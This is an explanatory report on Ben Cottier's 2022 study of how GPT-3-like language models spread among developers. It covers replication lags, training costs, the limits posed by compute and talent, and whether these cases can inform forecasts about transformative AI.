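# Does the spread of GPT-3-like language models tell us how transformative AI will spread?

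## The question and its terms

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI, which built it, described it in May 2020. It could translate, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers, and readers found its news articles hard to tell from human ones, but it was nowhere near a technology on the scale of the steam engine. Within two years several other developers had models about as good or better. In 2022 Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the research institute Rethink Priorities, examined how they got there and published the results in a series called *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. In the introduction he asked how transformative AI, a far more powerful technology that did not yet exist, might spread among companies, states and individuals, and he offered the language-model cases as a step towards an answer.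 It is not obvious that the spread of GPT-3-like models should tell us much about the spread of transformative AI.

### What GPT-3 was and what it took to build

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as a network with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model uses to guess the next word from the text so far. To train a model, the developer feeds it an enormous quantity of text, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the guesses. The trained weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who has the file containing them can run, alter and copy it. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on one hard disk, but no single AI chip on the market in 2022 had more than 80 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's developer, OpenAI,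 kept the file to itself and let customers send text to the model over the internet and get text back.

The model was interesting for its breadth. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead put an instruction, or at most a few dozen worked examples, in the text GPT-3 had to continue, and left its weights unchanged. Used this way, GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. That matched the best models that had been trained specially for the test and, like GPT-3, couldn't consult documents. It still did badly on other tests, including some that measured reading comprehension or the ability to judge whether one statement follows from another.

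Cottier counted four inputs to a project of this kind. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations that training takes and, more loosely, the chips that perform them. The number of operations is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, which would take ten million years on a machine that does a billion operations a second. Data means the training text. Its variety and relevance matter as well as its quantity, and repeating the same pages generally makes the model worse.

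Algorithmic insight covers new methods and better ways of using old ones. The Transformer, the network design used in GPT-3, was a new method. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that it beat an earlier design at translating English into French with 61 times less training compute. The scaling laws for language models, which relate a model's accuracy at prediction to its size, data and compute, helped developers use existing methods better by letting them work out in advance how much a bigger model would gain. The last input is talent, by which Cottier usually meant the number of people on a project times their level of skill. Other developers can easily adopt an insight once it is published, whereas a chip or an experienced engineer is available to only one project at a time.

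### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" (TAI) comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It means AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the one that farming or industry brought about. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any of three things would do:

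- AI that could perform every necessary function of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

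This is a high bar, and other writers set it lower. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) points out that some people use the term for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean something more drastic. Open Philanthropy later wrote a note purely to make clear how extremely large a change its staff had in mind, and Cottier uses the term in the same sense.

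The definition does not require TAI to be artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that sped up one crucial branch of science and was useless for everything else could qualify. TAI also need not be a language model or anything like one. Much of the case for learning from GPT-3 depends on the separate claim that it will be.

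### Two meanings of diffusion

Cottier used "diffusion" to mean that one actor acquires an artifact another actor already has. An artifact is any product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset, a piece of code or an algorithm. The second actor's artifact doesn't have to be identical, as long as it does roughly the same job. Cottier deliberately left "roughly the same job" vague, but for his case studies he set a threshold based mainly on training compute. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its weights for every word (a "dense" model), took at least 10^23 operations to train, and was trained on about as much data as the scaling laws recommend. GPT-3 itself took three times the minimum number of operations.

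Economists and many writers on AI policy mean something else by "diffusion". *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes the invention of a method, the development of products from it ("innovation"), the decision of a person or firm to use a product ("adoption"), and diffusion, the social process by which adoption rises. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models as the invention, an AI code editor as the product, and people making simple apps for themselves as the early adopters. The later stages can be slow. Electric motors made little difference to productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their ways of working. Access to AI also doesn't guarantee heavy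 use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Either kind of diffusion can happen without the other. If every hospital in a country relied on one company's model over the internet, adoption would be universal, but no other actor would have acquired the model. Ten laboratories might also own equivalent models that hardly anyone used. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) uses "diffusion" in a third sense, somewhere between these two, only for models that scientists in every country can afford to use and develop further. Under Cottier's definition, one laboratory with a copy is enough. From here on, this report uses "diffusion" in Cottier's sense and "adoption" for how widely a model is used.

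The difference in vocabulary reflects a substantive disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so policymakers should worry less about how fast developers advance. The technology has since improved, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than capability does. Someone who accepts this view may still want to know who will own the systems. Cottier focused on developers partly because he thought they were best placed to deploy what they build.

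### How an artifact gets from one actor to another

Cottier listed six routes.

- Open publication: the makers of an artifact release it to everyone, or agree to its release. BigScience, a research collaboration, did this in 2022 with BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's size whose weights anyone could download.
- Leak: someone makes the artifact public without the permission of all its makers. A researcher who receives a model's weights on condition of keeping them private, and then posts them online, has leaked them.
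- Theft: hackers or spies, for example, copy the weights from a developer's private servers.
- Extortion: one actor threatens another into handing the artifact over, as a government might if it told a company to surrender its model or close.
- Replication: a developer trains a model from scratch with the same design as an existing one, meaning to copy it, and comes within two percentage points of it on the tests that both have taken. Meta's OPT-175B, of May 2022, only just qualifies as a replica of GPT-3, with scores about 2% lower on average over 14 tests.
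- Incremental research: a developer changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better model. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced Gopher this way.

Someone who gets a model's weights through publication, leak, theft or extortion needs only the hardware to run the model. A developer who replicates a model or improves on it also needs training data, a training run and a team that knows how to conduct one. Training a new model on the answers of an existing one, now usually called distillation, takes less data and is harder to classify. Cottier treated the hostile version, in which an attacker rebuilds a model by querying it, as replication, but it fits his strict definition awkwardly because the attacker need not know the original's design.

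Cottier included incremental research on the list, although no existing object changes hands, because a laboratory able to improve on GPT-3 could probably have copied it, and because outright copies had become so expensive that there were few to study. This is reasonable, but it means that nearly any advance by a rival counts as diffusion, which makes it harder to distinguish how fast GPT-3 spread from how fast the whole field was moving.

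Multiple discovery occurs when two groups arrive at the same idea independently, often because they have read the same earlier work. Cottier's summary lists it with the routes, though he describes a route as the means by which one actor acquires what another already had, and in multiple discovery nothing passes from the first group to the second. It still belongs in the analysis because, to judge what a decision to publish changed, we have to estimate how close others were to the same idea. If a rival was about to find it anyway, keeping it secret would have delayed the rival very little, and publishing it helped correspondingly little.

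Most of the evidence concerns publication, replication and incremental research. Cottier was 80% confident that these were the most common and most important ways that models spread in his cases. He acknowledged that his method was more likely to detect these routes than theft, because researchers announce their results in papers and code repositories.

### Why it matters how AI spreads

Cottier named four things that diffusion affects, including when TAI arrives, who leads its development, and by how much. The leading developer is unlikely to be the first to think of every idea it needs, so it will reach TAI sooner if others share their ideas. A smaller company with more expertise in the area of a rival's published result may improve on that result before the rival does, and overtake it. Diffusion also changes the size of the lead, since a developer close behind can use what the leader releases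 at a fraction of the original cost. Developers far behind benefit less from the same releases because they are less able to understand or apply them.

Finally, the number of organisations that make models of any sort is a poor measure of the number of contenders for TAI, because nearly half of all the models come from smaller organisations or from ones that have released a single model. The number of organisations has certainly grown. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) reports that no more than two new producers appeared in any year before 2021, and that ninety-five appeared in 2023.

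Cottier thought these effects mattered mainly for safety. A developer with close rivals has less reason to spend time and money on making its system safe. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one deploys something dangerous, and makes agreement among them harder. He thought it plausible that tens of actors, possibly thousands, would one day be able to misuse AI on a catastrophic scale, but he worried more about systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. However, he noted that an actor that can use someone else's model has less need to build its own.

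His best guess was that diffusion does more harm than good if publication habits stay as they were in 2022. More people work on making AI capable than on checking it or making it safe, so shared knowledge mostly speeds up work on capabilities. He also had an intuition that it is generally easier to cause harm with AI than to prevent it. He said he had not reasoned the question through, and he did not want to stop diffusion altogether. He saw three benefits: outsiders can scrutinise the leading developers, safety researchers get models and tools to work with, and more actors can use AI to defend themselves. So he favoured spreading some artifacts, such as tools that make careful deployment easier, and holding back others.

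Advocates of openness make a broader case, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reviews at length. They argue that publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test it, speeds up useful work, and keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Cottier's list of benefits does not include the last of these. He counted a larger number of contenders as a danger, while these advocates see it as a large part of the reason to publish. Data on how GPT-3 spread will not settle which of them is right.

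Seger and colleagues agree that openness has so far done more good than harm, but expect that to change for some highly capable models. A patch usually fixes a flaw in ordinary software and reaches users automatically. Once a model's weights are published, a malicious user can train away its safeguards, fixes tend to be partial, and the developer cannot recall the model. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion about attack and defence tentative, and they think vetted auditors and researchers could provide many of the same benefits without full release. Their agreement with Cottier is not fully independent support, because Michael Aird, one of the paper's many authors, had managed Cottier and reviewed his whole study.

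Whichever side is right, the argument is about systems more capable than GPT-3 and depends on a forecast of how they will spread. Cottier gave three reasons why his cases could inform such a forecast. First, the way AI spreads might stay broadly the same until TAI arrives, especially if it arrives soon (the persistence claim). Second, TAI systems, or parts of them, might resemble the best language models of 2022, especially if essentially the same methods with more compute and data could be enough to produce TAI (the resemblance claim, which relies on the "scaling hypothesis"). Third, even if a great deal changes before then, knowing how AI has spread in the past gives a better idea of what could happen.

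## What the GPT-3 case studies found

Cottier looked closely at nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven met his threshold for a GPT-3-like model. The other two, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly worse than GPT-3, but he kept them because they looked like failed attempts at a model of that kind. He also surveyed, in less depth, every model he could find up to 1 September 2022, and counted 13 that met the threshold, again including GPT-3.

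### How Cottier studied the models

He started with a public database of AI systems, filtered it for language models above his training compute threshold, and asked people in the field what he had missed. He chose models for close study by how similar they were to GPT-3, whether their developers had meant to copy it, and how much GPT-3 seemed to have influenced them. The last criterion is reasonable in a study of diffusion, but it makes his later finding that GPT-3's publicity was an important influence less surprising.

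The project took about 500 hours, with most of the research done between April and August 2022. According to the summary on the Rethink Priorities website, Cottier interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, roughly 17 with experience of building large language models and 13 who worked on AI governance. He got first-hand information from developers of only three of the nine models studied: Gopher, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. For the others he relied on papers, press releases, code repositories and his own estimates. He recorded the results in a database, which he warned was incomplete and did not always use the most reliable sources available.

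Such sources would also be unlikely to reveal a theft. Two people who worked on security at Anthropic, another AI developer, could not think of a real case of model theft, but they would not have heard of one that was completely successful.

Most of Cottier's figures come with a 90% interval, shown in brackets below, which is the range he thought 90% likely to contain the true value. For training compute, the interval generally runs from half to twice his best guess. For the cost of a training run, it is wider, from 0.4 to 2.7 times his best guess. He was about 80% confident in each judgment of whether a model was worse than, similar to or better than GPT-3.

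### How long rivals took

DeepMind was the first developer to follow OpenAI. It finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Cottier thought Gopher was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. Other developers followed over the next two years.

| Training finished (estimate) | Model | Developer | Compared with GPT-3, in Cottier's view in 2022 |
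|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | PanGu-alpha | Huawei, Peking University and partners | Worse |
| December 2020 | Gopher | DeepMind | Better |
| May 2021 | HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | Perhaps as good |
| June 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | Similar |
| July 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Better |
| July 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | Probably as good, in Chinese |
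| September 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with state support | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| November 2021 | PaLM | Google | Better |
| January 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Worse |
| January 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | Similar |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | Similar |
| August 2022 (announced) | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | Probably better |

Google's LaMDA-PT and DeepMind's Chinchilla also met the threshold and appeared in the same period. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. As far as he knew, no university, state laboratory or volunteer group had built one alone, although he could not rule out secret work by intelligence agencies. The smallest company on the list, AI21 Labs, had raised a reported $34.5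 million before it announced its model.

Only two of these developers openly set out to copy GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent collective of researchers, started with that aim, but its largest model had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier counted it as the first successful replica, by a narrow margin on test scores.

Readers of the study told Cottier that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3, regardless of the test scores. One reader also questioned whether the comparison was fair, since OpenAI had improved its commercial version of GPT-3 after 2020. Cottier replied that Meta seemed to have used the original 2020 scores where it could, so the scores were probably comparable, but he accepted the main point. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely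 significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He wrote in the discussion that if he were starting again, he probably wouldn't have classed OPT-175B as a successful replication.

This makes 23 months a minimum. If OPT-175B does not count, the study contains no true replica. The nearest substitute is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced 27 months after the GPT-3 paper and offered to researchers on request. It was smaller than GPT-3 and worked in both Chinese and English, so it was not a copy. Cottier judged it probably better than GPT-3, but he had spent only about two hours on it.

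The two headline lags also measure different things. Both start in May 2020, when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, but the seven-month lag ends when DeepMind finished training Gopher, and the 23-month lag ends when Meta published OPT-175B. DeepMind did not publish anything about Gopher until December 2021, so by publication date it was 19 months behind OpenAI, while Meta was 23 months behind. Cottier's low-confidence guess was that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. If so, DeepMind finished training its model 14 months after OpenAI, and Meta finished 27 months after. Comparing when training finished is more useful for judging who could have built what, and it puts Meta, a well-funded follower, much further behind DeepMind, a leading laboratory.

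Some observers at the time expected a shorter lead. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, summarised a workshop held on 14 October 2020 with researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities. Some participants suggested that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. Counting from the GPT-3 paper, this was about right for the closest rival, DeepMind, which began training Gopher in November 2020, but too short for everyone else. HyperClova, the first publicly known rival, came after 12 months, and Cottier gave it only even odds of being as good as GPT-3. The suggestion was a remark in a discussion rather than a worked-out forecast, and Tamkin and colleagues do not say how close a copy the speakers had in mind.

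Other developers may also have matched GPT-3 without outsiders knowing when. Some of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and one reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021. If so, the capability spread when people changed jobs, which is hard to see in published papers.

### What a comparable model cost

The comparison between GPT-3 and OPT-175B is also the basis for the cost figures that Rethink Priorities published.

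| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute for the project | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The second row adds the cost of experiments, tests and failed runs. Cottier had no records of these for either project, so he assumed that a whole project takes between two and five times as much compute as its final run, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. Because he applied the same assumption to both models, the fall from $49 million to $6 million mostly repeats the fall in the first row and is not separate evidence that costs had dropped.

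Most of that sevenfold fall came from better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which can do 312 trillion. The two cost about the same to rent in 2022. The A100 also had up to 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the V100's 32, so a developer could fit a large model onto fewer chips and lose less time moving data between them. Altogether, Cottier thought the A100 could be up to six times more efficient.

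Meta also seems to have used its chips better. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, was reportedly 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B. Multiplying the gain in utilisation by the gain in peak speed gives a factor of about 5.6, which would account for most of the factor of seven. Cottier left utilisation out of his original explanation and added it in reply to a reader's question, cautioning that developers may not all measure it the same way.

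Published software and methods also made the work easier, but they probably reduced the size of the team more than the cost, because a developer still has to pay for the same number of operations however good the code is. Meta's $1.7 million figure also slightly overstates the saving, because it bought a worse model than GPT-3.

By the time OPT-175B came out, there was already a cheaper way to do it. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws along with its model Chinchilla. They predict a model's error at guessing text, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, D:

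L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is error that no amount of scaling removes. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 0.06 for the second term and 0.25 for the third, so most of its avoidable error came from too little training text. Cottier looked for the combination that needed the least compute for the same total error and got a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this model would need about 1.05 × 10^23, a third of what GPT-3 took. He estimated that the final run would cost $290,000 ($120,000–$780,000) for a developer with its own chips. The same predicted error does not guarantee the same performance on any particular task, and he had spent less time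 on this estimate than on the others.

Skill can partly replace money. Cottier calculated a project's compute budget by multiplying the number of operations in the final run by the rental price per operation at peak speed, adjusting for any discount and for experiments and failures, and dividing by utilisation. Before the other adjustments, GPT-3's operations would cost about $0.8 million on rented A100s. A team that reached 50% utilisation, spent only as much on preparation as on the final run, and owned its chips (which he assumed cut the price by 70%) could do the whole project for about $1 million. A less practised team that reached 30% utilisation, spent four times as much on preparation as on the final run, and rented at a 37% discount might need $8 million to $9 million.

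From this he concluded that in May 2022 only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million ($0.5–5 million). With about $10 million ($3–30 million), four people with two years' combined experience of training large models could have done it. He was 70% confident that this was roughly right, but admitted that his model was too simple, since utilisation doesn't rise in step with experience. At the time, he thought using a finished model was a smaller barrier than developing one, because even a very large deployment would cost about a fifth as much as development. He changed his mind about this in February 2023.

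### What held other developers back

Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle and engineering talent as the second, with data and ideas well behind. He estimated that, for an average project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (3–81) and 31 times as much as assembling the raw training text for GPT-3 (7–97). Once OpenAI had published its paper, nobody needed to discover anything important to repeat the work.

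He acknowledged that salaries are a poor measure of how scarce talent is. Training a model of this size means dividing the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, keeping them all in use, and diagnosing failures. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that universities struggle to hire engineers for this, because it takes different skills from a doctoral student's and academic careers don't reward it. Every laboratory that had succeeded had a team of at least ten. BLOOM may be an exception, because although dozens of volunteers and academics contributed, its lead engineer thought the engineering group had probably been three people. A university with $10 million and nobody to hire would have been no more able to train such a model than a good team with no chips. The evidence that compute and talent both mattered more than data or ideas is therefore stronger than the evidence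 that compute mattered most.

It is unclear why either of the two failed projects stopped, which makes them less useful for settling the order. PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on only about 40 billion tokens, using about a sixth as many operations. Cottier thought it about equally likely that its developers ran out of money, ran out of time, or met a technical fault they could not fix.

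EleutherAI looks like a better example. It had no budget and first used chips that Google lent to researchers, which were not enough. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, then provided free chips, but its budget was limited and chips were in short supply. Cottier gave this as the reason EleutherAI never replicated GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told him that the group probably could have done it with more chips. But after seeing a draft, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier was more doubtful, because teams tend to underestimate the problems of working at a scale they haven't tried.

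A former EleutherAI participant has said instead that the group stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. Both explanations could be true, since a group with few chips has good reason to decide that a smaller model is enough. But if choice played a large part, Cottier can no longer use EleutherAI as his clearest example of a team held back only by a shortage of compute.

### What helped them

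He also ranked the things that made development easier or more likely without being strictly necessary. Publicity about GPT-3 came first, then sponsored compute, then free software for training large models.

The publicity came from demonstrations on Twitter rather than from the paper, which OpenAI wrote to avoid attention and released without the blog post that usually accompanies a major result. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. In July 2020, people with early access began posting demonstrations, the most popular of which showed GPT-3 writing working computer code, and searches peaked within two weeks. This plausibly persuaded other developers to try building similar models. But Cottier was "very uncertain" whether the excitement had much effect on any particular leading laboratory's decisions, so the evidence for the factor at the top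 of his list is rather weak.

The effect of sponsorship is clearer, because neither EleutherAI nor BigScience could have trained its model without it. CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free compute because it wanted someone to test its hardware and show what customers would need for training large models. French research agencies gave BigScience a grant worth about €3 million to train BLOOM on a public supercomputer. However, sponsorship only brought such groups to about where the leading laboratories had been in 2020, and Cottier expected it to matter less to the development of TAI than diffusion among companies that can fund their own work.

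The most useful free software was Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA first released in 2019 and which handles much of the work of dividing a model among many chips. The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used it. Black found it frustrating to extend but "really fast". Cottier estimated that the lack of ready-made training code still delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (one to six months). He estimated a delay of two weeks (one to six weeks) for OPT-175B, probably shorter because Meta had more engineers to write its own code.

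These examples led Cottier to the idea of a diffusion cascade. A developer can keep a model's weights secret, but other people go on publishing related work, and each publication makes the model easier to replicate. OpenAI released neither GPT-3's weights nor its training software. The Megatron-LM team then worked out how to train models on thousands of chips, and published its methods and code in April 2021. EleutherAI released a large collection of training text, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. OpenAI itself published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that a developer must choose before training starts. Copying them saved EleutherAI about a month (zero to three months). Cottier thought that publishing these settings generally saves someone replicating a model 8% of the compute (1–20%).

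Cottier scored the ingredients of the cascade from one to five by how much they had sped up diffusion. Software tools got five, methods that accumulate across many papers got four, and smaller published models and datasets got three. The scores are his own judgment, but whatever their exact values, a developer who wants to slow the spread of a model has to think about its tools, data and methods as well as its weights. The developer cannot control what others publish, but it can delay its own publications. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have released the GPT-3 paper four months sooner than it did, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thought both delays had probably slowed diffusion significantly, but did not estimate by how much.

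### What DeepMind and Google lacked

Free tools and sponsored chips did little to help the strongest competitors. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI published it. According to Rethink Priorities, they were held back because they had not appreciated how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. OpenAI had published its own scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, so competitors could already read the relevant theory. But a large company may still hesitate to spend millions of dollars on the assumption that a trend will continue, and GPT-3 showed that this one did.

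This explanation fits Google better than DeepMind. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. Google finished PaLM 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. At DeepMind, work on larger language models had begun soon after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, though Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier thought it plausible that researchers at DeepMind understood the potential of scaling about as well as those at OpenAI, and that OpenAI was more willing to bet on scaling.

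His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work on scaling by six months, with a 90% interval from one month to 18. He first estimated when people would have expected a model trained with that much compute. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022. The upper edge of the trend, where the most expensive models lie, pointed to July 2020, and one researcher's offhand comment suggested May 2021. He weighted these dates 30%, 50% and 20%, and concluded that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early (5–17). He then reduced this to six because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and the leading laboratories had been taking more interest in language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

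The figure is therefore an informed guess, with an interval running from almost no effect to most of the time Google took. It still matters for the comparison with transformative AI. If the best-equipped rivals were slow mainly because they had not been persuaded, that part of the lag is a poor guide to the future, since they no longer need persuading that larger training runs are worthwhile. A lag caused by a shortage of chips or engineers could last much longer.

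## What makes a past case informative, and how GPT-3 compares with other cases

Cottier's figures describe one kind of model over little more than two years. A past case is informative about transformative AI (TAI) if learning about it should change a reasonable forecast of how TAI will spread. This test is easier to meet than requiring TAI to spread just as GPT-3 did. A case can shift a forecast a little even if it differs from TAI in many ways. The forecast may not change at all if the case only confirms what forecasters already believed, even when it closely resembles TAI.

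### How far a case should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of some event in the spread of TAI. Call g the probability that the GPT-3 case generalises to this question, a the forecast if it does, and b the forecast if it does not. Then

forecast = g × a + (1 − g) × b

If the case does not generalise, the forecaster must rely on other evidence, so b is roughly what someone who had never heard of GPT-3 would forecast. The case therefore moves the forecast by g × (a − b).

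To illustrate with invented numbers, a forecaster is estimating the chance that a second developer will have a comparable system within a year of the first transformative AI (TAI) system. The forecaster would say 40% on other evidence alone, and 80% if certain that TAI will spread as GPT-3 did. If there is a 50% chance that it will, the forecast is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, which is 20 points higher than without the GPT-3 case. If that chance were only 10%, the forecast would be 44%, only four points higher. If the forecaster would say 40% even when certain that TAI will spread as GPT-3 did, the case would not change the forecast, whatever the chance that it generalises.

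A reader asked Cottier how sensitive his study's conclusions were to the choice of GPT-3. He answered that this was hard to quantify, but his "off-the-cuff intuition" was that the likelihoods he gave for general claims would change by 20 percentage points, on average, if his cases turned out not to generalise at all. For example, a claim he held at 80% might drop to 60%.

The 20 points correspond to g × (a − b), not to the whole gap between a and b. Cottier had already tried to allow for counterexamples when he set his confidence levels, so his published likelihoods correspond to the forecast on the left of the formula. If he thought the cases had an even chance of generalising, a and b would have to be 40 points apart. The remark is only a reply in a comment thread, and it averages over claims of very different kinds. But it fits with what he wrote elsewhere, that many of his main conclusions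 rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. Without the case studies, he would have been less sure of those conclusions but would still have had some grounds for them.

### Numbers, rankings, mechanisms and possibilities

A single value of g is too crude for a whole case, because some parts of it carry over more easily than others. The table lists four kinds of lesson from GPT-3, from most to least fragile.

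| Kind of lesson | Example from GPT-3 | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A copy took 23 months | Nearly everything: chip prices, budgets, secrecy, how much rivals want a copy |
| Ranking | Compute held developers back more than talent did | Which of the two is scarcer |
| Causal mechanism | Published tools lower the cost of copying | People still publish tools, and copiers can still use them |
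| Possibility | A well-funded rival can catch up within a year | No new barrier makes it impossible |

Philosophical work on when findings from one setting apply to another gives some support for this order. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. The relevant variables may have different values, a cause may have a stronger or weaker effect, or a causal link in one population may be missing from the other. The 23 months would carry over to TAI only if GPT-3 and TAI matched at all three levels, or if the differences cancelled out. The claim that published tools make copying easier needs only the causal structure to match, because it holds whether the tools save a copier one month or ten.

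Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, are even more doubtful that effect sizes carry over to other cases. A cause rarely produces its effect alone. It needs "helping factors", and their mix is usually specific to the place studied, so researchers should seldom expect an effect of the same size elsewhere. The effect may even reverse, if the cause helps when combined with some factors but harms when combined with others. So a mechanism is more likely to carry over than an effect size, but it isn't guaranteed to.

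Lessons that are likely to hold in other cases tend to be unsurprising. Most people would have guessed, without any case study, that free software makes copying cheaper or that a rich company might catch up in a year. In the formula, g is high but a is close to b. A reliable figure for the lag would change many forecasts, but g is very low for the 23-month figure. The most useful lessons are therefore likely to be mechanisms that people hadn't expected, or whose strength they had misjudged. One good candidate is Cottier's finding that the best-equipped rivals were slow partly because they doubted the value of a bigger model. Another is his diffusion cascade, in which other people's publications gradually undo the secrecy of a developer that publishes little.

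### How to judge whether a case carries over

For some subjects, one case is enough. Cartwright (2011) gives the example of the charge on an electron, which one good experiment can establish for all electrons. Establishing the colour of swans takes many observations from many places. Cartwright also writes that "causality is dicey", because many causes work only through complicated interactions with their surroundings. The spread of a technology among companies and states is clearly more like these causes than like the charge on an electron.

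*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) describes a kind of nutrition project that seemed to work in one place but not in another. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a project taught mothers about nutrition and supplied extra food for their children. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall. The Bank then paid for a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, according to Save the Children, malnutrition was as common in the areas with the project as in those without it. Families there often gave the child the project's food instead of its usual meals, which went to someone else. The project had also taught mothers, but men did the shopping and in many households the mother-in-law was in charge of the food.

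Rol and Cartwright suggest that "counsel whoever distributes the food" might have worked in both places, although "counsel the mother" did not. Cartwright's general point is that more abstract principles usually hold more widely, which is another reason to rely on mechanisms rather than numbers. But an abstract principle is useful only to someone who knows what it means in the particular case. "Copying gets easier when someone else pays for the compute" may well be as true of TAI as it was of BLOOM, which French research agencies paid for. To apply it to TAI, a forecaster would need to know who could pay for a large enough training run, and the GPT-3 case is little help in working that out.

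Two cases can be similar overall without one being a good guide to the other. GPT-3 and a future system might share a network design, a developer and a programming language, but differ in the one respect that decides how fast the system spreads. A book review on a World Bank blog objects that people who compare cases by similarity often have no clear reason for noting some characteristics and not others.

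The philosopher of science Daniel Steel discusses the problem at length in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel starts with "simple induction", the policy of assuming that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott notes that this policy perversely makes an inference look better justified the less a researcher knows about the two cases, because the researcher can point to fewer differences. Someone who thinks TAI will spread like GPT-3 because nobody has shown that it won't is making this mistake.

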